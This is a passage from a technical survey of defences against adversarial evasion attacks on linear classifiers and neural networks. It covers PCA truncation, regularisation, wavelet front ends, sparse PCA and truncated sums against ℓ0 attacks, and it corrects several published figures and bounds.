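On the smartphone records, Bhagoji and colleagues kept 70 of the 561 components, a similar proportion to that on MNIST. At a budget of 0.5, the attack success rate fell from 77.3% to 48.3%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. The share of correctly classified records that withstood the attack therefore rose from 22.7% to 51.7%, and robust accuracy more than doubled even after counting the extra errors on clean data.

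Still, the defense reduces accuracy by more than twice as much here as on MNIST and gives much less protection. It lowers the attack's success rate by 29 points, compared with 79 on MNIST. One possible reason is that the 561 activity features are summaries that engineers designed to tell activities apart, so fewer of them may be expendable than MNIST's pixels. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

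### Figures that disagree

The 2017 paper gives inconsistent figures for how much accuracy the defence loses at k = 80. It gives 0.22% in one place and about 1.2% in another, while the accuracies in its table differ by 0.88 points. Expressing the loss as a fraction of the original accuracy doesn't reconcile them, since 0.88 is 0.96% of 91.52. The table is the safest guide because it lists the measured accuracies. The difference hardly matters next to a 72-point gain in robust accuracy, but it matters when comparing truncation with another defence that loses little accuracy. On 10,000 digits, the three figures correspond to roughly 20, 120 and 88 extra errors.

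The paper also describes an increase in the attacker's budget from 0.65 to 0.93 as twofold, but the increase is 43%. On MNIST the budget increases sixfold, so no single factor describes the benefit, which depends on the dataset, on k and on the success rate at which one compares the budgets.

### Seven strengths of regularisation

Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, changing only the regularisation. They controlled it with C, which multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so C is the inverse of λ and a large C means weak regularisation. They tried seven values of C, the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 10.

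The deviation angle, between the weight vector and the line through the class means, rose from 0.048 of a right angle with the strongest regularisation to 0.92 with the weakest. It rose by nearly the same amount each time C increased tenfold, so the values in between can be estimated. The last column of the table applies the formula for the average distance to the boundary, which is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

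| C | Deviation angle | Average distance, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4° | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | about 44° (estimated) | 72% |
| 1 | about 70° (estimated) | 35% |
| 10 | 83° | 13% |

Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. At C = 0.1 or above, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. Reducing C from 1 to 0.01 would have roughly doubled the average distance to the boundary and also improved clean accuracy. Some regularisation can improve both when the training set is finite, but not with unlimited Gaussian data, where accuracy is highest with no penalty.

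With the strongest regularisation, the weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7. As regularisation weakens (larger C), the weights first develop broad, smooth patterns, and from C = 0.1 upwards they look increasingly like random noise.

To connect this with variance, Tanay and Griffin removed the direction through the class means and ran PCA on what was left. They sorted the resulting 783 components by variance into 27 groups of 29 and measured each SVM's weight on each group. For C between 0.0001 and 0.01, the high-variance groups had the most weight. For C of 0.1 and above, weight shifted towards the low-variance groups. At the most accurate setting, the weight on each group closely followed the standard deviation of the data in it.

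No SVM put weight on the last five groups, which contain 145 components with essentially no variance. Any benefit from truncation must therefore come from removing the components above them, which vary a little.

### Whitening and pixelwise normalisation

Besides whitening the images before training, Tanay and Griffin tried *pixelwise normalisation*, a common preprocessing step that rescales each pixel according to how much it varies. With C chosen for the best performance, both transformations made the classifier slightly more accurate on clean images.

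| Transformation | Test error | Deviation angle, in right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| PCA whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Both angles are larger than the angle of any SVM trained on the raw pixels, including the one with almost no regularisation. A developer who looked only at test error would have picked pixelwise normalisation, although its average distance to the boundary is 8% of the maximum.

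A pixel near the edge that is white in one training image out of 10,000 and black in all the others has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Normalisation therefore stretches it by a factor of 100, which reduces the penalty on that pixel's squared weight to a ten-thousandth of its usual value. A few such peripheral pixels dominated the learned weights, so an attacker could change the label by altering them without altering the digit itself.

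After PCA whitening, a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the label. The figure is this small because of rounding errors. Some components should have had no variance, but the computation left a tiny residue in them, and whitening magnified it until those components dominated the weight vector. An ordinary greyscale image can't store a change that small, since its smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. This doesn't protect the classifier, because a single step in the wrong pixel is far larger than the change needed. Tanay and Griffin note that random changes would also disrupt this classifier, even though it performs very well on normal data.

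Their remedy, mentioned in a footnote, is to set a minimum variance below which a component is not rescaled. This would stop whitening from magnifying rounding errors. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, no component is stretched by more than a factor of 10. But a component just above the minimum would still be stretched almost tenfold, and weight on it would incur only about a hundredth of the normal penalty. Pixelwise normalisation produced an angle of 0.95 from pixels with small but genuine variance, so a minimum just high enough to exclude rounding errors would probably leave much of the weakness in place.

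These results support part of the case for the PCA defence: a linear classifier is easy to evade when its use of low-variance components is penalised only lightly. They don't establish that penalising those components more heavily, or removing them, works better than an ordinary penalty. Anti-whitening penalises them more heavily, but Bhagoji and colleagues measured its effect on a neural network.

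### Could regularisation alone have produced the gain?

A good part of the improvement attributed to PCA probably comes from correcting the penalty, though the two studies are not enough to show how much. The truncation results above compare each defended SVM with a single undefended one. If the undefended SVM's penalty was too weak, some of the improvement came from correcting it.

Truncation to 80 components multiplied the budget needed to fool half of the test set by 5.9. In the estimates for 3s and 7s, lowering C from 10 to 0.01 multiplies the average distance to the boundary by 5.8. The close match is a coincidence, since the tasks and measures differ, but it shows that a penalty can move the boundary of a linear SVM by as much as truncation did.

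Truncation mostly removed the link between low variance and high weight in Bhagoji and colleagues' SVM. Stronger regularisation had a similar effect in Tanay and Griffin's experiment.

With fairly strong regularisation, Tanay and Griffin's two-class SVM had a test error of 2.7%, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6. Bhagoji and colleagues' undefended ten-class SVM reached that failure rate at 0.5. Most of this ninefold gap could come from the difference in tasks, because an attacker can move a digit towards the nearest of nine other classes in the ten-class task but has to turn every 3 into a 7 or the reverse in the two-class task.

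The required ℓ2 change also depends on image size. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the pictures from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, it rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side length, while the error stayed at 2.7% and the altered digits looked much the same. ℓ2 budgets are therefore only comparable between images of the same size.

There are also reasons to doubt that a stronger penalty would do as well as truncation on all ten digits. The clean accuracy of Bhagoji and colleagues' SVM fell by 0.88 points at k = 80, so the undefended classifier was getting some useful information from the discarded components. They also had about five times as many training images as there are 3s and 7s, which makes overfitting less likely. The penalty that gives the best clean accuracy could then be weaker than in the two-digit task, and a penalty strong enough to match the robustness of truncation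 would also reduce accuracy.

LinearSVC's ten separate classifiers could make that drawback worse. Each is trained on about nine times as many examples of other digits as of its own, and if very strong regularisation gives the classifiers poor biases, the scores for different digits may become hard to compare. Truncation may avoid this problem because it leaves the penalty on the remaining components unchanged.

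Truncation might also help by reducing the effect of chance patterns in small training sets. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning Systems through Dimensionality Reduction and Denoising*, Bao ran a small test of this with SVMs trained on artificial data in which the classes differed only in the first of two features. Over 20 runs with fresh data, the boundaries varied drastically when the SVM used both features and stayed close to the true boundary when it used only the first. PCA would have correctly dropped the second feature, because the difference between the classes gives the first a larger overall variance. But stronger regularization would also have steadied the boundary, and the test doesn't include that comparison.

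A direct test would be to train SVMs on all 784 components and on the top 80, using the same wide range of penalties for both, and compare robust accuracy between classifiers with equal clean accuracy. If the truncated SVMs were still more robust, the advantage would be due to truncation. The test would take little computation, since Steunou and colleagues note that the exact distance for a linear classifier needs only the score of each input and one matrix-vector product for the weights.

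### Later work

These are old results on small datasets, and later studies of PCA as a defence have tended to use other classifiers instead of repeating the SVM measurements. Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, studied neural networks. In their 2025 experiments, Steunou and colleagues fed the projected data to a small neural network and compared ordinary PCA with a sparse version. They found the same trade-off in k, with more components giving higher clean accuracy and slightly less robustness.

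Bao's project comes closer to the missing comparison because it varies the strength of a penalty on a linear classifier and measures the smallest successful attack. Bao trained logistic regression classifiers to distinguish 7s from 9s in MNIST, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer pixels in use. For classifiers that used between 784 and 10 pixels, Bao searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier label each 7 as a 9. Accuracy hardly changed as the number of pixels fell to 300, and it was still above 91% with 10.

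The average ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes needed for evasion shrank as the number of pixels fell, so by the usual measure the classifiers became easier to attack. Bao argues that the same change is a larger part of a smaller input, and therefore divides each distance by the largest distance possible with the remaining pixels. On that scale, the ℓ1 distance was more than 10 times as large for the smallest classifier as for the largest, and the ℓ2 distance was three times as large.

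That apparent gain comes entirely from the rescaling. For ℓ2, the rescaling divides the change by the square root of the number of pixels, which alone raises the result 8.9 times when the number of pixels falls from 784 to 10. A tripling on Bao's scale therefore means that the actual ℓ2 change fell to about a third of its original size. An attacker limited to a fixed ℓ2 change would find the sparse classifier much easier to fool.

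The rescaling has no effect under ℓ∞, so the increase of about 40% in the required change there is real. This fits the theory, since the lasso penalises the ℓ1 norm, which is the dual of ℓ∞. A regularisation baseline for PCA therefore has to penalise the dual of the attacker's norm, or it will make truncation look better than it is.

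## Sparse representations and sums that discard extreme terms

Deleting principal components from a fixed weight vector cannot increase its ℓ2 norm, which suits a defence against ℓ2 attacks. The effect of an ℓ∞ attack, however, depends on ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, and deleting components can increase that sum.

For example, suppose a classifier uses only the first of five features, so w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The defender keeps only the part of the input that lies along the component (0.71, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35). The effective weights become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Their length is 0.71, so an ℓ2 attacker moves the score 29% less. But their absolute values add up to 1.5, so an ℓ∞ attacker moves it 50% more. With 784 pixels, the same construction multiplies the ℓ∞ attacker's effect by 14.5. Principal components of images usually involve most of the pixels, so keeping only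 some of them also risks strengthening an ℓ∞ attacker.

Two research groups have tried projecting images onto directions that each involve few pixels. Against ℓ0 attacks, where the attacker can change a few features by any amount, no linear projection is enough, so the defender has to replace the classifier's weighted sum.

### Keeping the largest wavelet coefficients

A wavelet is a pattern of light and dark that covers one patch of an image and is zero elsewhere. A wavelet basis contains patterns of several sizes at many positions, and any image is a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. For a handwritten digit, a small share of the coefficients captures most of the picture.

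In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) put a "sparsifying front end" before the classifier. It computes an input's d coefficients, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image. Unlike PCA truncation, it keeps different patterns for different images, so the defended classifier is linear only among images for which it keeps the same patterns.

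Write ψ₁, …, ψ_d for the patterns, and assume that each has length 1 and that all are at right angles to one another. The coefficient of x on pattern i is ψᵢ·x. Let P be the projection that keeps only the patterns in the kept set. If x has just K non-zero coefficients and a change e doesn't alter the kept set, the front end turns x + e into x + Pe. The score then changes by

w·(Pe) = e·(Pw),

so the effective weights for this input are Pw. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacks have these effects:

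| Situation | Attack | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No front end | ε sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ |
| Front end, uninformed attacker | ε sign(w) | ε·abs(sign(w)·Pw) |
| Front end, informed attacker | ε sign(Pw) | ε‖Pw‖₁ |

To estimate the reduction, Marzi and colleagues model the weights as independent random draws with a mean and median of zero. Without the front end, the attack moves the score by about εdA, where A is the average absolute weight.

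For the uninformed attacker, each kept pattern contributes (sign(w)·ψᵢ)(w·ψᵢ). In the expanded product, the terms that pair two different pixels average zero. The terms that pair a pixel with itself average A times the square of that pixel's entry in ψᵢ. Those squares add up to 1, so each kept pattern contributes A on average. The total is εKA, a fraction K/d of the original effect.

For the informed attacker, the triangle inequality gives

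‖Pw‖₁ ≤ Σ |ψᵢ·w| ‖ψᵢ‖₁, summed over the kept patterns,

with equality if the patterns don't overlap. If ‖ψᵢ‖₁ grows no faster than log d, the remaining fraction is O(K polylog(d)/d), where polylog(d) is some fixed power of log d. Marzi and colleagues write N for the number of features, so their factors are K/N and O(K polylog(N)/N). A longer follow-up, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, summarises the reduction as "roughly K/N", which leaves out the extra factor for the informed attacker.

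That factor matters at realistic sizes. Keeping 16 of 784 coefficients reduces the uninformed attack to 2% of its original effect. If each kept pattern covers 4 × 4 pixels evenly, ‖ψᵢ‖₁ is 4. If the patterns also don't overlap and the weights are normally distributed, the informed attack retains about 8% of its effect. A projection onto 16 directions that spread over the whole image and are chosen independently of w would leave about √(K/d), or 14%. With random weights, most of the reduction comes from having few dimensions, and using localised patterns reduces the effect by a further factor of nearly two.

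### Are the weights random?

The weights of a trained classifier are not independent draws. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, a strongly regularised SVM that separated 3s from 7s had smooth weights that looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. Patterns that represent the digits well will also represent such a weight vector well. In the extreme case, if w lies entirely in the span of the kept patterns, Pw equals w and the front end does not weaken either attack.

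A classifier with random weights would do no better than chance. A more realistic model of w is a useful part, which resembles the data, plus noise from overfitting. The front end removes most of the noise and leaves most of the useful part, so the factor K/d describes its effect on the noise. Regularisation also removes this kind of noise, and the theory gives no reason to think that wavelets do it better.

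### When the kept set changes

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the coefficient on pattern i by at most ε‖ψᵢ‖₁. Let M be the largest ‖ψᵢ‖₁ in the basis and λ the absolute value of the smallest coefficient that the front end keeps. The attack can shrink a kept coefficient to λ − εM and raise a discarded one from zero to εM. The kept set therefore stays the same if

λ/ε > 2M.

For example, if the largest patterns cover 4 × 4 pixels evenly and ε is 0.25, λ must exceed 2. Localised patterns meet the condition more easily, so Marzi and colleagues expect wavelets to work better than the cosine transform, whose patterns extend across the whole image. A smaller K also helps, since the weakest kept coefficient is then larger, but it removes more of the image. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues recommend keeping 1–5% of the coefficients.

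The derivation assumes that the discarded coefficients are exactly zero, but in real images they are merely small. The safe condition then requires the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest discarded one to exceed 2εM, which is much harder to meet. For example, a front end might keep the larger of the two features in the input x = (3.0, 2.9). The patterns are the features themselves, so M = 1. With w = (1, −0.5), the front end passes on (3.0, 0), and the score is 3.0. If an attacker changes the input to (2.94, 2.96), the front end keeps the other feature and passes on (0, 2.96), which lowers the score to −1.48.

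This attack has an ℓ∞ size of 0.06. The published condition appears to hold easily, since 3.0/0.06 is 50, well above 2M, which is 2. Without the front end, the input scores 1.55 and the attacker needs a change of 1.03 to flip the label, so the front end has made this input about 20 times easier to attack.

### Results with wavelets on MNIST

Marzi and colleagues trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, once on ordinary images and once on images for which the front end had kept only 2% of the wavelet coefficients. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 with pixel values from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

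| Accuracy | No front end | 2% of coefficients kept |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Uninformed attacker | 0% | 97.31% |
| Informed attacker | 0% | 94.62% |

The front end even improved clean accuracy slightly. Other pairs of digits gave similar results, and the best share of coefficients was between 1% and 5%.

However, 94.62% is only an upper limit on the robust accuracy, because the informed attack assumes that the set of kept coefficients won't change. Marzi and colleagues found the condition for this "approximately satisfied" when they kept 1–5% of the coefficients. When they kept more, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, so it could not have been optimal. They explain that it was attacking the "wrong subspace". They add that better iterative attacks are easy to devise, but they don't test any because they consider a front end that keeps so many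 coefficients to be of no practical interest. An attack that deliberately swaps kept and discarded coefficients would also be a useful test when only 2% are kept.

The experiment also departs from the theory, which requires patterns at right angles to each other. The Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7 wavelet in the experiment uses one set of patterns to compute the coefficients and another to rebuild the image. P is therefore not symmetric, and the informed attacker should follow the signs of Pᵀw instead of Pw. The two sets are similar, so this error is probably small.

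Like the PCA experiments, this one has no well-regularised baseline. Under ℓ∞ attacks, that baseline would be an SVM trained on the untransformed features with a penalty on ‖w‖₁. Without it, we can't separate the effect of the wavelets from the effect of better weights.

### Principal components that use few pixels

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue kept a fixed linear projection but replaced ordinary PCA with *sparse PCA*. Like PCA, sparse PCA finds directions along which the data vary a lot, but it also limits the sum of the absolute values of each direction's entries, which forces most entries to be zero or close to zero. On MNIST, each component used about 39 of the 784 pixels (5%). A direction of length 1 that uses 39 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of at most √39, or about 6.2, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift the input along it by at most 0.62, compared with up to 2.8 for a component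 that uses every pixel.

Steunou and colleagues apply the usual distance formula to a linear classifier on these components and call the result a certificate. With the components as the rows of W, weights u on them and a margin of m(x) = y(u·Wx + b), the certified distances are

m(x)/‖Wᵀu‖₁ under ℓ∞ and m(x)/‖Wᵀu‖₂ under ℓ2.

The same formulas hold for ordinary PCA, so sparse PCA is more robust only if it makes the norm of Wᵀu smaller relative to the margin. Steunou and colleagues argue that it does, using two bounds:

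- ‖Wᵀu‖₁ is at most ‖u‖₂ times the sum of the lengths of the columns of W.
- ‖Wᵀu‖₂ is at most ‖u‖₂ times the *operator norm* of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

Each column of W belongs to one pixel. The paper argues that zeros in W shorten the columns, which lowers both bounds and so increases both certified distances.

Under ℓ∞, this can happen but doesn't have to. In their definition of sparse PCA, every row of W has length 1, so making some entries zero makes others larger, and the squares of all the entries add up to r, the number of components. If the components together use only p pixels, the column lengths add up to at most √(pr), so the bound tends to fall when whole pixels drop out. It may not fall when each component uses few pixels but different components use different ones.

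Four features and two components are enough to show this. Compare

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

with the sparser pair

(1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2.

Half the entries in the second pair of columns are zero, but the column lengths add up to 2.83 for both pairs. The two pairs also span the same plane, so an SVM with the ordinary penalty learns the same classifier from either. Sparsity helps only when it changes which information the projection keeps or how heavily the classifier penalizes different parts of that information.

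The argument fails under ℓ2. The components of ordinary PCA are orthogonal unit vectors, so ‖Wᵀu‖₂ equals ‖u‖₂ and the operator norm is exactly 1. No matrix whose rows have length 1 can have a smaller operator norm, so sparse PCA can at best match PCA on this bound. It may do worse, because sparse components need not be orthogonal, and two components at an angle of 60 degrees have an operator norm of 1.22. Shrinking W wouldn't help, since a classifier can offset a smaller W with a larger u. Sparse PCA could still increase ℓ2 robustness by keeping directions that separate the classes better, but these bounds are no reason to expect that.

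### Larger measured gains under ℓ∞

Steunou and colleagues compared the two kinds of PCA on MNIST and on CIFAR-binary, a set of 12,000 greyscale photographs of aeroplanes and frogs from the CIFAR-10 collection. They kept between 100 and 200 components and varied the attacker's budget from 0.01 to 0.20.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, sparse PCA was much more accurate than ordinary PCA. On MNIST, a one-step attack that moved every pixel by the full budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while accuracy with sparse PCA stayed above 95%. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Stronger attacks that take many small steps widened the gap. On CIFAR-binary, both methods were less accurate, but sparse PCA was still substantially better.

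Under ℓ2 attacks, the two methods performed about equally on MNIST at small budgets, but sparse PCA declined more slowly as the budget grew. Its advantage was clearer on CIFAR-binary. Sparse PCA was also slightly better against an attacker who could only submit images and observe the output probabilities.

The analysis of the norms would predict a larger gain under ℓ∞. But Steunou and colleagues used the same range of budgets for both norms, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 allows a far weaker attack than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 produces an ℓ2 change of 5.6, 28 times the ℓ2 budget. The gap under ℓ2 may be narrower partly because the attacks were too weak to distinguish the methods clearly.

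The experiments also don't test the certificates, because the classifier applied to the projection was a neural network with two hidden layers. Steunou and colleagues report no certified distances for either kind of PCA. Training a linear classifier on each projection and comparing exact robust accuracy under both norms would show how much of the advantage remains without the network.

### One unlimited feature defeats a weighted sum

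An ℓ0 attacker with budget k may change any k features by any amount (k no longer denotes the number of components). Against a linear classifier, the attacker can produce either label for any input by changing one feature with a non-zero weight. PCA truncation, whitening and sparse PCA don't help because they all leave the classifier linear.

In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) state that every linear classifier has a robust error of 50% once the attacker can change at least one feature (k ≥ 1). By their definition, however, the error is 100% for any linear classifier with a non-zero weight, and 50% is the error of a classifier that ignores its input.

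Their alternative, *FilTrun* (short for filtration and truncation), first discards features that are too easy to exploit. It then multiplies each remaining feature by its weight, drops the k largest and k smallest products wᵢxᵢ, and adds up the rest. This sum, called a *truncated inner product*, leaves out any single product that an attacker makes enormous.

Take five features with w = (2, 1, −1, 4, 1) and x = (0.6, 0.9, −0.6, 0.1, −0.5), and suppose the attacker may change one feature. They change the first from 0.6 to −10.

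| | Products wᵢxᵢ | Ordinary sum | Truncated sum, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| After the attack | −20, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 | −18.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Only the ordinary sum changes sign. Changing the first feature to −10 million would still give a truncated sum of 0.5.

No other change to a single feature lowers the truncated sum further. In *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024) prove that, when all weights are non-zero, the lowest truncated sum an attacker can reach is the sum of the d − 2k smallest original products. The attacker makes the k largest products very negative, and the classifier drops those along with the k largest of the remaining products. Here that leaves the three smallest, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which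 add up to 0.5.

An attacker who can change two features succeeds on this input. With k = 1, the classifier drops only one of the two extreme products. With k = 2, it keeps only the middle product, which in the worst case is the smallest original product, −0.5.

The 2021 paper uses a looser bound, under which the truncated sum after the attack differs from the original full sum by at most 8k times the largest |wᵢxᵢ|. In the example, this bound is 9.6 and the actual difference is 2.1. The exact worst case differs from the full sum only by the 2k largest products, which reduces the factor from 8k to 2k.

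The 2021 paper also repeats a claim from earlier research that every piecewise-linear classifier, including common neural networks, fails completely against ℓ0 attacks. This claim must have exceptions, because the truncated sum is itself piecewise linear. For any fixed order of the products, it adds the same d − 2k of them.

### Discarding the most informative features

Delgosha and colleagues decide which features to discard by returning to the model with two Gaussian classes and assuming that the features are independent within each class. Let νᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ be the number of standard deviations between zero and the class mean of feature i. They scale the problem so that the squares of the νᵢ sum to 1, which makes the best clean accuracy Φ(1), or 84%.

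FilTrun discards the features with the largest |νᵢ|, which are the most informative about the class. An ℓ0 attacker is limited in how many features it can change but not in how much it can change each one, so it gains most by corrupting the most informative features. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the best rule instead drops the features on which the classes differ least.

Suppose one feature accounts for half of the total ν², and the other half is spread thinly over a huge number of features. Let the attacker's budget be at least 1 but far too small to affect the thinly spread half. If the classifier discards the informative feature, its accuracy is Φ(√0.5), or 76%, with or without the attack. If it keeps that feature and uses only truncation, its clean accuracy is still 76%, because truncation nearly always drops the feature's product as an extreme. Under attack, accuracy falls to about 71%, because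 the attacker makes other products very negative, and truncation then keeps the informative feature's product exactly when that product is negative. Filtration prevents this by discarding the informative feature.

Delgosha and colleagues illustrate filtration with a different example, in which filtration does not matter. The first feature has a class mean of d^(−1/3), and the others have a smaller mean, proportional to d^(−1/2). According to their bound, discarding the first feature raises the budget the classifier withstands from about d^(1/3) to about d^(1/2). But the exact worst case is the full sum minus the 2k largest products, and the first feature contributes only one product, which shrinks to zero as d grows. The classifier therefore withstands budgets up to about d^(1/2) whether or not it keeps the first feature.

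### How many changed features a classifier can withstand

For independent features, let F be the set that the classifier keeps and ν_F the corresponding part of ν. Delgosha and colleagues prove that FilTrun satisfies

robust error ≤ 1/√(2 ln d) + 1 − Φ( ‖ν_F‖₂ − 16k √(2 ln d) ‖ν_F‖_∞ / ‖ν_F‖₂ ).

The subtracted term is the loss from truncation, which is small when no single feature dominates and grows in proportion to k. If all features are equally informative, each νᵢ is 1/√d, and the term vanishes as d grows, provided k stays well below √d. The classifier's error then approaches 16%, the same as without an attacker.

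They also prove that no classifier can withstand budgets much above √d in this case, by constructing an attack that removes all information about the label from the features. Suppose the true class and all the means are positive. The attacker leaves negative features unchanged. For each positive feature, the attacker computes how likely its value is in the negative class relative to the positive class, keeps the value with that probability, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. For the negative class, the attacker does the reverse. Afterwards, each feature has the same distribution in both classes.

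The probability of changing a feature is 2Φ(νᵢ) − 1, or about 0.8νᵢ when νᵢ is small. With 784 equally informative features, the attacker makes about 22 changes on average. In general, the number of changes needed is proportional to √d. Delgosha and colleagues call this a phase transition. Apart from logarithmic factors, an attacker with a budget below √d has no effect in the limit, and one with a larger budget reduces every classifier to guessing.

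The transition is sharp only when d is very large. With 784 features and k = 1, the first term of the error bound is 27%, and the whole bound exceeds 100%. The bound doesn't fall below 50%, the error of guessing, until there are about 30,000 features. Using the exact worst case would replace the 16 in the formula with 4 and lower the required number of features to about 2,500. Calculating the worst case directly for 784 equally informative features gives a robust accuracy of roughly 78% when the attacker changes one feature and 53% when the attacker changes five. Truncation therefore loses most of its benefit long before the attacker's budget reaches the theoretical limit of √784 = 28 features.

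The transition can disappear when some features are more informative than others. In one example, Delgosha and colleagues divide the features into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give every block the same share of the total ν². For a budget of k = d^α with α between 0 and ½, the best robust accuracy in the limit is Φ(√(1 − 2α)), which declines steadily from 84% at α = 0 to 76% at α = ¼ and 50% at α = ½. (They print 1 − 2α without the square root, which would give 69% at α = ¼.) Robustness reduces clean accuracy here, because the classifier must discard more of the informative features to defend against a larger budget.

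For independent features, FilTrun matches the best possible classifier in the limit. To choose F, the defender ranks the features by |νᵢ| and discards those with the largest values until the discarded values add up to k ln d. When features are correlated, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and the best rule is unknown.

### Other noise, training and generalisation

The independent-feature model assumes Gaussian noise with known parameters. In *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022) allow other noise distributions. Each feature equals the class mean ±c/√d plus independent noise with a known density q. Instead of wᵢxᵢ, the classifier sorts the log-likelihood ratios

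ln[ q(xᵢ − c/√d) / q(xᵢ + c/√d) ],

drops the k largest and k smallest, and sums the rest. For Gaussian noise, each ratio is proportional to xᵢ, which gives back the truncated sum. The threshold is again √d. The proof requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere, and it assumes that every feature has the same noise and the same class difference, so there is nothing to filter out.

Choosing F generally takes a lot of computation because there are 2^d possible sets of features. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) avoid this search by choosing the weights that minimise the robust error of the truncated classifier. Training can then discard a feature by giving it a weight of zero. They prove that this method is also optimal in the limit for Gaussian classes with independent features.

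For their experiments, they put truncated sums into the first layer of neural networks and trained the networks on attacked images. On MNIST, they compared a network that drops the 10 largest and 10 smallest products in each sum with an ordinary network that had the same adversarial training. The attack was a random search that could set pixels to values far outside the normal range. After 5,000 queries per image, the accuracies were:

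| First layer | No attack | 3 pixels changed | 5 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Truncated | 98.7% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 58.8% |

Truncation did not reduce clean accuracy here. The true robust accuracies are probably lower than the measured ones, though, because a random search can miss successful attacks. With 8 changed pixels, the truncated network's accuracy was 85.9% after 300 queries, 73.2% after 1,000 and 58.8% after 5,000, and nothing suggests it had stopped falling. On CIFAR colour photographs, truncation raised accuracy under an 8-pixel attack from 26.4% to 53.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

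Much of truncation's advantage depends on letting pixels take impossible values. A second attack was designed to fool each MNIST network by changing as few pixels as possible. When pixels could reach 100 times their normal range, the median number of pixels changed was 1 for the ordinary network and 17 for the truncated one. When pixels had to stay within the normal range, the medians were 13 and 21. A defender who rejects or clips invalid pixel values would therefore get most of the protection without truncation. Truncation is more useful for data whose values have no natural limits.

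These classifiers also have to learn from a finite number of examples. The 2024 paper by Delgosha and colleagues proves that, for any distribution of the data, a truncated linear classifier trained on attacked examples approaches the robust accuracy of the best classifier of that type as the number of examples n grows. Apart from a smaller term for bad luck in the sample, the shortfall is at most a constant times

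√( d ln(en[C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)]/d) / n ),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm and C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j features out of d. For 784 features, k = 5 and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the square root is about 0.86. Delgosha and colleagues don't specify the constant, and unless it is well below 1, the guarantee says almost nothing at this scale.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the fewest errors on attacked examples, which is a hard optimisation problem. Simulating the attacker is easier, because finding the exact worst case requires only sorting the products. Truncated linear classifiers could therefore be trained and tested against optimal ℓ0 attacks on real data, but Beliaev and colleagues' experiments used neural networks and a random search.

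## The same transformations in front of neural networks

Researchers have tested PCA as a defence more often on neural networks than on linear classifiers, and some of that work is relevant to linear classifiers too. Bhagoji and colleagues measured anti-whitening only on a network, and nobody appears to have measured it since. Carlini and Wagner also tested only networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the best-known criticism of PCA as a defence.

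A neural network passes its input through several layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, as a linear classifier does, and then applies a fixed non-linear function. In a *fully connected* network, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The defender inserts the matrix B as an extra first layer and keeps it fixed while training the other layers.

Neural networks can have the same weakness as linear classifiers. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking* attributes it to decision boundaries that run nearly parallel to the data, much as Tanay and Griffin did for linear classifiers. The paper proposes preprocessing the data as a remedy.

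### Attacks that are only approximate

The exact formula for the smallest successful change does not apply to a network, because its boundary is curved. A successful attack still proves that the network is vulnerable at that budget, but when an attack fails, a better one might have worked. Robust accuracies measured by attacking a network are therefore upper limits on the true values.

Bhagoji and colleagues ran three informed attacks. The Fast Gradient attack takes one step under ℓ2, and the Fast Gradient Sign attack takes one under ℓ∞. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches repeatedly for the smallest ℓ2 change, so it is slower than the Fast Gradient attack but finds smaller changes.

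### Truncation and anti-whitening on a small network

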